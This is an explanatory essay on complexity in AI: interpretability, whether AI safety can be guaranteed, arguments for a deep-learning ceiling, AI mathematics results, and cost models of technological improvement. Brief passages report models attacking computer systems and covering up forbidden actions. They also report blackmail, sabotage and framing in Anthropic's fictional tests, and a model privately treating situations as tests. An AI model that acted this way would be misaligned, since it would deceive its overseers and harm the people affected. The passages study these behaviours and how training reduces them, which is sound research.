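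Some later researchers are more optimistic. Early studies found that many single units, or neurons, seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 an automated study at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now blames this largely on poor tools and on flaws in older networks. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. The audits suggest that roughly 90% of these outputs have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood.

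Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. The figures are close to Loosemore's picture of a mind that is 99% understandable and 1% opaque. His argument required the opaque part to hold the whole system together. The audits don't show whether the unexplained neurons do this, but researchers could find out by switching them off.

Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from enough to predict what the network will do, just as a list of every employee's job would not tell an outsider what a company will decide. But it can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in openly available models by what activates them and what they add to the output. Using these neurons, they could steer a model's behaviour about as well as with methods that need special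 training. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Two leading research groups no longer aim mainly for a full account of a network's mechanisms. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could address directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult.

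This is some evidence for a disconnect, though "difficult" is a much weaker claim than "impossible". Lindsey also gave reasons unrelated to complexity. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need answers about such incidents long before anyone could complete a theory.

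Anthropic's team has had more success with partial descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the words must have carried much of the information. The training does not directly reward true explanations, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Anthropic now uses tools of this type for some of its monitoring, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

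### Can anyone guarantee that an AI will be safe?

Loosemore told Yudkowsky that nobody could absolutely guarantee a friendly AI. He inferred this from the global-local disconnect, because a guarantee would require deriving the whole system's behaviour from its mechanisms.

The corollary is too strong if it covers every guarantee. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of small trained networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 internal units, and the proofs covered every input in a specified range. So it is possible to prove that a trained network behaves in a certain way, provided that the network is small and the property is precise.

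Loosemore's conclusion fits large language models well. They have billions of weights, while the aircraft networks had about 13,000, and nobody has a definition of "friendly" that a proof could use. Instead of proof, developers rely on the other grounds for confidence that he allowed. They train a model to behave well, test it, and hope that the good behaviour carries over to untested situations.

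Whether trained behavior carries over to new situations depends on the training. The best evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment, reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which mainly used Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional situations that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, it misbehaved in 22% of tests on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

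But training on situations similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The researchers then tried conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These looked much less like the test, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier material. The resulting model also did better in a separate audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

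Lindsey's update, seven months later, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that the most obvious training generalised poorly. They learned which kind generalised well by trying many sets of data, rather than working it out beforehand. Some of the results surprised them, and they then proposed that reasons generalise better than examples. This resembles the experimental approach Loosemore recommended, and it produces useful rules but no guarantee.

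If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand such tests, the rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million conversations. This estimate assumes that the conversations resemble the tests and that the model behaves the same way in both. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which it treated a situation as a test without saying so.

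The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is looking for a method between testing and proof. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan. Researchers would detect each structure in a network as it forms during training and use these structures to estimate how often the finished network would fail catastrophically. They would then train the network to lower that estimate. If a model fails once in a billion uses, a million tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an estimate based on the network's structures would not require observing one.

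Winer calls this a "hoped-for pipeline". It requires estimators that get more information from a network's structure than they would from running the network with the same effort. If the network were computationally irreducible in the respects that matter for safety, no such estimators would exist.

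## Have trained networks reached a ceiling?

Loosemore criticized people who designed minds by hand. Since 2022, several prominent researchers have argued that current methods for training networks will stop improving before they reach human level, though they disagree about what is missing.

### Marcus: no machinery for exact reasoning

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Marcus argued that because deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is a way of recognising patterns, it works well on cases that resemble its training examples and badly on outliers. In one of his examples, a Tesla in self-driving mode failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road, and its driver had to take over. In another, Marcus and a colleague gave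 the language model GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, and it continued: "drink it. You are now dead."

Marcus thought trained networks lacked a way to manipulate symbols. In algebra, the rule x = y + 2 works for every value of y, including values nobody has tried. A network that learned the same rule from examples between 1 and 100 may go wrong at 5,000. As evidence, he cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time so players can't memorise it. A program built entirely on symbols beat the best deep learning entries by three to one.

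Marcus also doubted that scaling laws would help. He argued that they measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension, and that they are observations that might stop holding. But he didn't expect AI as a whole to stop advancing. He wanted hybrids of networks and symbols. He counted AlphaGo, a Go program that combines a network with a search through possible moves, as a successful hybrid. He stood by the essay two years later in *Deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*.

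### LeCun: no model of the world

Yann LeCun, who helped to invent the networks that Marcus criticised, argued in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, that learning by predicting the next piece of data works only for text and other data made of discrete units. A language model can give a probability to each of 50,000 possible next tokens, but no program can list every possible next frame of a video. Much of each frame, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, is also unpredictable.

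LeCun wants networks to predict an abstract summary of what will happen, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves. A machine could use such a network, called a "world model", to predict the results of several actions and choose the best. Israeli and Goldenfeld did something similar with cellular automata, discarding detail until they found something they could predict.

In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun also argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, because a four-year-old has seen as much data as the biggest language model. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, that makes about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the size of a text of 30 trillion tokens. This overstates how much information the child receives, because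 one second of vision looks much like the next. Blind children, who LeCun says rely on touch, presumably take in far less data, yet they grow up just as intelligent.

Even if his conclusion is true, it also might not limit developers' main models, because developers now train those on pictures as well as text. LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI, a company in Paris that will build world models, according to CNIL's *From language models to world models*.

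### The AAAI survey

The most widely quoted evidence for a ceiling is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as the view of 475 researchers about large language models. The question was about all current approaches, so the doubt is broader than reported. But the sample was weaker than the article suggests. About 20% of the 475 were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If a similar proportion answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is out of somewhere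 between 150 and 260 people who had chosen the subject.

Other answers in the poll suggest what respondents had in mind, though they can't establish what would cause a ceiling. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires, which is close to Marcus's view. According to The Decoder, the weaknesses listed in the accompanying report include long-term planning, continuous learning and memory for particular events. The report did not treat human-level AI as impossible, and according to its chapter on robots there are "no intrinsic obstacles" to machines with human-level performance.

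### Sutskever: poor generalisation

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling". Companies could rely on one recipe of putting more text and computing power into a bigger network. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

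Sutskever thought the basic problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will probably have a worse career than one who does well after 100. Poor generalization would explain why a model can excel on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He suspected that developers made this worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the tests.

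Sutskever accepted that people learn to see and move quickly because evolution has prepared them. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have shaped them. He therefore inferred that people have a better method of learning.

In an interview, Sutskever said he expected current work to "go some distance and then peter out", and guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified three days after the interview came out that scaling would keep bringing improvements and progress would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

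### Are these arguments about complexity?

Marcus thinks networks lack a component that computer scientists already understand. LeCun objects to the data and objective used to train them, and Sutskever objects to how much practice they need to learn. None of them makes the complex systems argument that the parts of a mind interact in ways that prevent people from designing one. Marcus and LeCun want people to decide which components a mind needs, which Loosemore warned against. LeCun's plan, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* previewed in 2022, is a set of modules with assigned jobs.

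Sutskever came closest to Loosemore when he recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. An engineer building a good decision-maker might never have thought of including emotions, and Loosemore's opaque 1% of the mind was supposed to be like that. But Sutskever suggested that emotions act as a "value function", which tells a learner how well things are going before the final result is known. He thought they might be simple enough for people to map. A mechanism that researchers can describe like this is not opaque in Loosemore's sense, though it took an accident to reveal its importance.

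### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of Marcus's claim because a single wrong step invalidates a proof, and a new theorem is by definition absent from the training data.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 by 10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Erdős knew that grids with a carefully chosen spacing have more, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture false, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported.

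Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from September 2026, tested a different ability. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved it in the 1990s. Anthropic's AI agents had to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a computer to check every step, which nobody had done before. By Anthropic's account, dozens of agents working under one researcher finished in 11 days.

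In November OpenAI released results on linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan, such as the most profitable mix of products, within limits on materials and time. One result was an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and limits, not on how many digits the numbers have. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades.

The other result concerned the many-dimensional shape that the limits define. A standard method for these problems moves from corner to corner along the shape's edges. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough to get from any corner to any other, where n is the number of flat faces and d the number of dimensions. For a cube, which has six faces and three dimensions, three edges are enough. In 2010 Francisco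 Santos found a shape that needs 5% more than n − d edges. Specialists still disagreed about whether *any* polynomial in n and d could be an upper bound on the number of edges needed. OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial can.

The proof checker Lean has accepted OpenAI's 57-page disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much computing the work took, what it asked the model to do, or how far people steered the model. Outsiders therefore can't tell how independently the model worked.

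There were many other such successes. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists well over a hundred papers that an unreleased model produced by early October. Some were checked in Lean, and others may contain errors. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) reports major AI-driven results in every area of mathematics, many of them related to questions that Kalai had posed or studied. In late November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, mentioned formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They also cited a reported Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the most famous conjecture about prime numbers as a special case.

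Marcus's essay gave readers no reason to expect any of this from deep learning. He can partly defend it, because Lean manipulates symbols, and a network that works with Lean is arguably the kind of hybrid he recommended. But the networks had to find the steps, and Lean only accepted or rejected them. For the unit distance problem, human mathematicians did the checking instead of Lean.

The results are weaker evidence against Sutskever's argument. In mathematics, a program can often score an attempt automatically, so developers can give a model the equivalent of the first student's 10,000 hours of practice. A model could become an excellent mathematician this way and still be slow to learn a job in which nobody can score each attempt.

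### Failures on easy questions

Kelly and colleagues at Google looked for the opposite kind of evidence, using an exam of 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so that a lucky answer to one is not enough.

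The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. The same models could solve every group when given several tries, so they had the ability but did not apply it reliably.

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes four steps without error 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and a hundred steps only 5% of the time. A proof checker kept errors from accumulating in the Fermat project, but much ordinary work has no equivalent.

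The exam makes models look worse than a random set of easy questions would. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they favoured failures that would look absurd. The errors are still informative, because visual perception accounted for 73% of them and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. LeCun would expect this from systems that learned mainly by predicting words.

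There is no longer a clear gap between people and models on tests of purely verbal common sense, such as Marcus's cranberry juice prompt. The website for SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, used to claim that ordinary people beat every model, but that claim is now crossed out. The human score was 83.7%, though it came from only nine people.

*HumanVQA* (2026) gives some evidence that models from different companies fail on different pictures. We would expect them to fail on the same ones if vision were a hard limit of the method they share. The paper compared people with eleven strong models on questions about images. At least 85% of participants answered 518 of the questions correctly. All eleven models solved 261 of these, and nine or more models failed on only two. On each of the other 255, at least one model failed but at least three succeeded. All eleven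 models also correctly answered another 18 questions that at most half of the participants got right.

### What are "current methods"?

Whether the forecasts have failed depends on which methods they covered. When Marcus wrote, the leading language models learned almost entirely by predicting text. ChatGPT's developers added reinforcement learning from people's rankings in 2022. From 2024, developers used problems with checkable answers to train models to reason at length before responding, and by 2026 they were running teams of agents. Sutskever had heard that some companies were already using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for predicting text.

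Marcus may have been right if "current methods" in 2022 meant only a bigger GPT-3. Nobody will ever know for certain because developers moved on, though the fact that they felt they needed to is mild evidence in his favour. If the phrase meant networks that get their abilities from training rather than hand-written rules, it covers everything that came later, and the record is strongly against him. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why *scaling* would not lead to AGI, which is the narrower reading, but the essay's title and most of its examples were about deep learning as a whole.

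This defence is weaker for the AAAI respondents, because reasoning models were already in use when their report came out in March 2025. The report cites one of them, DeepSeek's R1.

Both sides can abuse the ambiguity. A sceptic can call each success the product of a new method, and an optimist can call each new idea a kind of scaling. Sutskever said that if someone finds a better way to train models, it is unclear whether that counts as scaling or just a better use of computers. Forecasters can avoid this problem by describing the method when they make the forecast. For instance, a sceptic in December 2026 might say that no network trained by gradient descent will reach human level by predicting data and practising scored tasks, however large it is and however many copies work together.

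Loosemore's claim about method is less exposed to this problem, because he condemns a way of choosing parts rather than a particular technology. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning don't return to choosing parts that way, since training still sets the weights. Agent teams might, because people often decide what each agent should do and how the agents should communicate. A team of dozens also has many parts that remember, adapt and respond to one another. If designers run into a global-local disconnect in modern AI, agent teams are a likely place for it.

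### What would count as a ceiling?

A low score on one test is not a ceiling, and neither is a disappointing year. A convincing case would need all of these:

- Several generations of models stop improving at tasks that people do well, although developers have used at least ten times more computing power and tried the obvious changes in training.
- The tasks are fixed in advance, but with fresh questions each time, so that leaked answers can't inflate the scores.
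- The scores are clearly below what people achieve, and not merely near the top of the scale, where flawed questions prevent any further rise.
- Models from different companies fail in the same places. Sutskever also expected a stall to look very similar across companies.

No result up to December 2026 meets these conditions. Reliable vision is the best candidate, but Kelly and colleagues published their exam only in November, so it can't yet show a trend. The failures in *HumanVQA* are also scattered, which counts against a shared limit.

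Even a real ceiling would not show that Loosemore's explanation is right. If Marcus or LeCun is right, adding the missing component should produce a lasting rise in scores. If tangled interactions are the cause, each repair should damage something else, as with Sutskever's two bugs, and overall performance should stay flat however many repairs engineers make. Developers could look for this by recording what each change in training does to abilities it was not meant to affect.

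## How interacting parts slow the improvement of a technology

Allen and Greaves predicted only a slowdown when they described the complexity brake, and a technology can slow down without ever reaching a ceiling. They did not give the brake a mathematical form, but research on manufacturing costs comes close to providing one. In 1936 T. P. Wright studied the cost of building aircraft. Researchers have since found that the cost of many products falls by roughly the same percentage each time total production doubles. A typical figure is 20%, so the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th.

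In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues tried to explain this pattern and why some technologies improve much faster than others. In their model, how fast a technology improves depends on how many parts of its design change whenever an inventor changes one.

### Trial and error with linked components

The model treats a technology as n components, which can be parts of a product or steps in a process. One step might be moving a box across a room, which a factory could do with a forklift or a conveyor belt. Each component has a cost, and the total cost c is the sum of them all. In the simplest version, changing any component affects the costs of d components, namely itself and d − 1 others. Inventors then repeat these steps:

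1. Pick a component at random.
2. Identify the d components that a change to it would affect.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, keep them all. Otherwise, keep the old ones.

When parts interact, inventors can't change one part without accepting the changes it requires in others. A conveyor belt that is cheaper to run than a forklift is no use if it requires a new floor that costs more than the belt saves.

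This makes success much rarer as d rises. Suppose that new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each component now costs 0.1. With one component, the chance of an improvement is 1 in 10. With two, the new costs must add up to less than 0.2. All the possible pairs of costs fill a square with sides of 1, and the pairs that are good enough fill a small triangle in one corner, with an area of 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.02, or 1 in 50. The same reasoning works for larger groups, and for a later stage when each component costs only 0.05:

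| Components affected (d) | Chance of success at 0.1 each | Chance of success at 0.05 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 1 in 1,778 |
| 10 | 1 in 3.6 million | 1 in 3.7 billion |

Halving the costs halves the chance of success when d is 1, but divides it by 1,024 when d is 10.

Some components are harder to improve than others even on their own, and the model represents this difficulty with a number, γ. The chance that a component's new cost falls below a small value x is proportional to x^γ. The table assumes that γ is 1. If γ were 2, halving x would quarter the chance for a single component. In general, halving all the costs in a group of d components divides the chance of success by 2^(γd).

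### From the chance of success to a power law

The average progress per attempt is the chance of success multiplied by the average saving from a success. The chance is proportional to c^(γd), and the saving is proportional to c, because inventors can only save a share of whatever cost is left. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=-K\,c^{\,\gamma d+1}$$

Here t is the number of attempts so far, dc/dt is the average change in total cost per attempt, and K is a positive constant that depends on n, d and γ. For a single component with γ = 1, the chance of success is c and the average saving is c/2, so dc/dt is −c²/2. The solution of the general equation is

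$$c(t)=c(0)\left(1+\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-1/(\gamma d)}\qquad t_0=\frac{1}{\gamma d\,K\,c(0)^{\gamma d}}$$

where c(0) is the cost at the start and t₀ sets how long the early phase lasts. Once t is much larger than t₀, the cost is proportional to t raised to the power −1/(γd). This is a power law, the pattern that researchers had found in factories. If γd is 3, doubling the number of attempts reduces the cost to 79% of what it was, close to the typical 80%.

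Late in the process, halving the cost requires multiplying the total number of attempts by 2^(γd). With γ = 1, that factor is 2 for d = 1, 8 for d = 3 and 1,024 for d = 10. Inventors who had already made a million attempts would halve the cost again when their total reached two million, eight million or about a billion, respectively.

The exponent does not depend on n, the number of components. More components lengthen the early phase, but in the long run a design with a thousand components improves by the same percentage per doubling as one with ten, if d and γ are the same. This matters for the complexity brake because a system with more parts need not have more links per part, and a machine with many parts but few links per part could keep improving quickly.

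Growth in an industry may hide the slowdown. If the total number of attempts doubles every year, the cost halves every γd years, so it falls at a steady rate even though each improvement takes more attempts than the last. That rate still depends on the number of links, d. With γ = 1, the cost would halve every year if d were 1, but only every ten years if d were 10.

In the model, links between parts slow improvement but do not by themselves create a ceiling. The cost keeps falling towards zero however many attempts inventors have made, because McNerney and colleagues assumed that a new cost can always come out arbitrarily close to zero. Real components may have minimum costs, such as the price of their raw materials, and the total cost could then never fall below the sum of those minimums.

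### Bottlenecks

Components in real designs differ in how many others they affect. Replacing a car's engine may require changes to the gearbox, frame and cooling system, while replacing a seat cover affects nothing else. McNerney and colleagues therefore let d vary between components, and write d_j for the number of components that a change to component j affects, including j itself.

A component can get cheaper whenever inventors change something that affects it. Suppose a new engine affects four components, including the engine itself, and inventors can make the engine cheaper only by changing it. Every improvement to the engine then has to work for all four components at once. But if a new fuel pump affects only the pump and the engine, inventors can also make the engine cheaper by changing the pump, and those attempts succeed far more often.

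A component's pace in the long run depends on the easiest change that affects it. The component whose easiest change is hardest sets the pace of the whole technology, because the others become cheap and it accounts for more and more of the remaining cost. The general measure of design complexity is

$$d^*=\max_i\;\min_{j\text{ affects }i}\;d_j$$

Each component i has a smallest d_j among the components that affect it. The largest of these minimums is d\*, and the exponent becomes 1/(γd\*).

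Bottlenecks also affect how smoothly a technology improves. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components. When four components shared the worst value, costs fell fairly steadily because the components' random variations averaged out. When a single component was much worse than the rest, the cost stayed level for long periods, which an engineer could easily mistake for a ceiling, and then dropped suddenly.

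### Stuck on a low peak

In a related model, search can stop altogether. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) studies how proteins evolve, but researchers have since applied its model to inventions. A design has N parts, each set to 0 or 1. A part's contribution depends on its own setting and the settings of K other parts. (This K is unrelated to the constant in the cost equation.) For each part, the model assigns every combination of these settings a random contribution between 0 and 1. The quality of the design is the average contribution of its parts.

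Kauffman and Weinberger give an example with three parts, each linked to the other two:

| Design | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

If an engineer starts from 011, changes one part at a time and keeps only improvements, the only possible first step is to change the first part, which gives 111 and a quality of 0.70. Changing any one part of 111 makes the design worse, so the engineer stops there. The best design, 100, is two changes away, but to reach it the engineer would first have to accept a worse design.

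Researchers call such a map of designs and their quality a fitness landscape, and 111 is a local peak. Altenberg (1997) explains in *NK Fitness Landscapes* that the peaks come from conflicting constraints. A change that improves one part's contribution may reduce the contributions of the parts linked to it. With no links, there is only one peak, and any series of improvements leads there. When every part depends on every other, the landscape for a design with N parts has about 2^N/(N + 1) peaks on average, or roughly 50,000 for 20 parts.

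Kauffman and Weinberger simulated searches on many such landscapes. For designs with 96 parts and links placed at random, the searches ended at these average heights:

| Links per part (K) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 48 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality reached | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

A random design has an average quality of 0.5, so a long search achieves little when the links are dense. In fully linked designs, the quality a search reaches falls from 0.66 with 8 parts to 0.58 with 96. Kauffman called this decline the complexity catastrophe, and it does not happen if K stays small while N grows. Simulations also suggested that the best possible design is about as good in large systems as in small ones. So good designs exist, but a search that changes one part at a time rarely reaches them.

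A few links between parts give better results than none. Without links, each part has the better of two random values, which is about 0.67 on average. Links increase the number of possible values for each part, and a few links don't create many conflicts.

Solow, Burnetas and colleagues (1999), in *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model*, showed that the complexity catastrophe follows from the model's mathematical assumptions and is not an inevitable result of evolution. One especially harsh assumption is that changing a part gives every contribution linked to it a new random value, so a contribution that was excellent before the change is no more likely than any other to be good afterwards.

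McNerney and colleagues make a similar assumption, but their inventors never get stuck for good because they redraw a whole group of linked components at once. This lets them jump to any combination within the group, although the chance of finding a good one may be tiny. Kauffman and Weinberger's search takes one small step at a time and never accepts a worse design, so it can get stuck. Dense links can therefore either slow improvement or stop it, depending on how people search.

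### Evidence from patents

Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson tested Kauffman's idea in 2001 using US patents. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing (2016), in *Innovation through exaptation and its determinants*, describe the measure, which they also used. The patent office files each invention under one or more subclasses, and Fleming and Sorenson treated these as its components. They began by scoring how easily each subclass j combines with others:

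$$E_j=\frac{\text{number of other subclasses that have appeared with } j}{\text{number of earlier patents in } j}$$

They then calculated a patent's interdependence by dividing its number of subclasses by the sum of their scores. Suppose a patent has two subclasses. One has appeared in 100 earlier patents alongside 50 other subclasses, so it scores 0.5. The other has appeared in 200 earlier patents alongside 20 others, so it scores 0.1. The patent's interdependence is 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3. If both subclasses had scored 0.5, the interdependence would be 2.

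Fleming and Sorenson found that inventions with intermediate interdependence were the most useful, judging by how often later patents cited them. This fits the NK simulations, where a few links gave the best results. McNerney and colleagues were explaining how fast a technology improves, not how good a single invention is, so the finding doesn't contradict theirs. But Fleming and Sorenson's measure of interdependence is indirect, since two patent subclasses may rarely appear together either because their parts interfere with each other or because nobody has had a reason to combine them.

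Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the prediction about speed. They compared 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. Listing every link in each technology would have required interviewing many engineers, so they instead counted six words or word stems, including "prevent", "undesir-" and "overcom-", in about 100 heavily cited patents per technology. They had read a sample and found that these words usually signalled that one part was causing trouble for another. Aircraft patents used them most often, and patents for CT scanners used them least.

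Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The rate of improvement had a correlation of 0.56 with the inverse of the word count, which accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. In 20 random selections of 14 technologies, the correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81. These results moderately support the model, though inventors in a slow-moving field might also write more about its problems *because* progress is slow.

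### Near-decomposable design

In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, described the standard way to avoid these problems, which is to build a system from stable groups of parts. He imagined two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by phone calls. The first has to start again after every interruption, because an unfinished watch falls apart. The second builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and finally joins the ten larger groups, so an interruption ruins only the group he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, the first watchmaker has about 1 chance in 23,000 of finishing each watch he starts. The second finishes about 90% of his groups on the first try.

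Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each group interact strongly but the groups interact only weakly. Grouping parts this way greatly speeds improvement in the model of McNerney and colleagues. With γ = 1, halving the cost of 12 components that all affect one another takes 4,096 times as many attempts. If engineers can divide the components into four separate groups of three, the factor falls to 8.

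The arrangement of the links can matter as much as their number. Altenberg reports that if the parts of an NK design form a row and each depends only on its K nearest neighbours, a computer can find the best design in a number of steps that grows as 2^K × N. If the links can run to any part and K is at least 2, the problem is NP-complete, so most computer scientists think that no fast method can solve every case. Trying one change at a time works about equally well in both cases, so an engineer has to know about the row arrangement to benefit from it.

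Grouping also has drawbacks. The groups have to connect, and a change to the connection may affect all of them, so the connection can become the bottleneck. Manufacturers usually respond by making the connection a standard, such as the shape of a plug. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing point out that such standards prevent designers from exploring some possible designs, including some that might be better. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, Sun Microsystems used standard processors in its computer workstations, which for years were less powerful than Apollo's more tightly linked custom designs. Sun eventually overtook Apollo, which found it hard to keep up its pace of innovation.

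Some technologies are hard to divide into independent parts. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with high-power machines. Chip designers can electrically isolate one component from the next because a chip processes information, which takes very little power. In a high-power machine, designers must match the components to each other so that they transfer energy efficiently, and the components also produce heat and other side effects. Limits on weight and size lead designers to give one part several jobs, which adds more interactions between parts.

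When engineers can't remove the interactions between parts, they can try to understand them. IBM, Xerox and others spent millions of dollars on inkjet printing but produced only fragile, unreliable devices, because the ink, the heating elements and the electrical pulses all affected one another. Hewlett-Packard succeeded after its researchers studied the physics of bubbles in superheated liquids. MIT Sloan Management Review compares such knowledge to a map for climbers in fog. The model of McNerney and colleagues leaves out this knowledge, since the simulated inventors draw new costs at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better.

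### How well does this fit AI?

The model does not describe how a neural network learns its weights. Training uses gradient descent, which takes small, calculated steps from the current weights. Redrawing a billion linked weights at random and keeping only improvements, as in the model, would make almost no progress.

The model would behave very differently if each attempt made small changes, even random ones. Suppose each attempt changed the cost of every affected component by a random amount between −10% and +10%, instead of drawing a new cost from scratch. Half of all attempts would then reduce the total, whatever the value of d and however low the cost had already fallen. Each halving of the cost would take roughly the same number of attempts as the last, and links would no longer cause a slowdown. This version is too optimistic, because it assumes that a 10% saving is as easy to find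 at the end as at the beginning. But it shows that the slowdown depends on the rule for making attempts as well as on the links.

A scaling law also doesn't measure design complexity, because many different processes produce power laws. In the 2022 formula for language models, one part of the error falls as the number of weights raised to the power −0.34, almost exactly the exponent the cost model gives for γd = 3. But that formula describes the effect of making a network bigger, while the cost model describes the effect of trying new designs.

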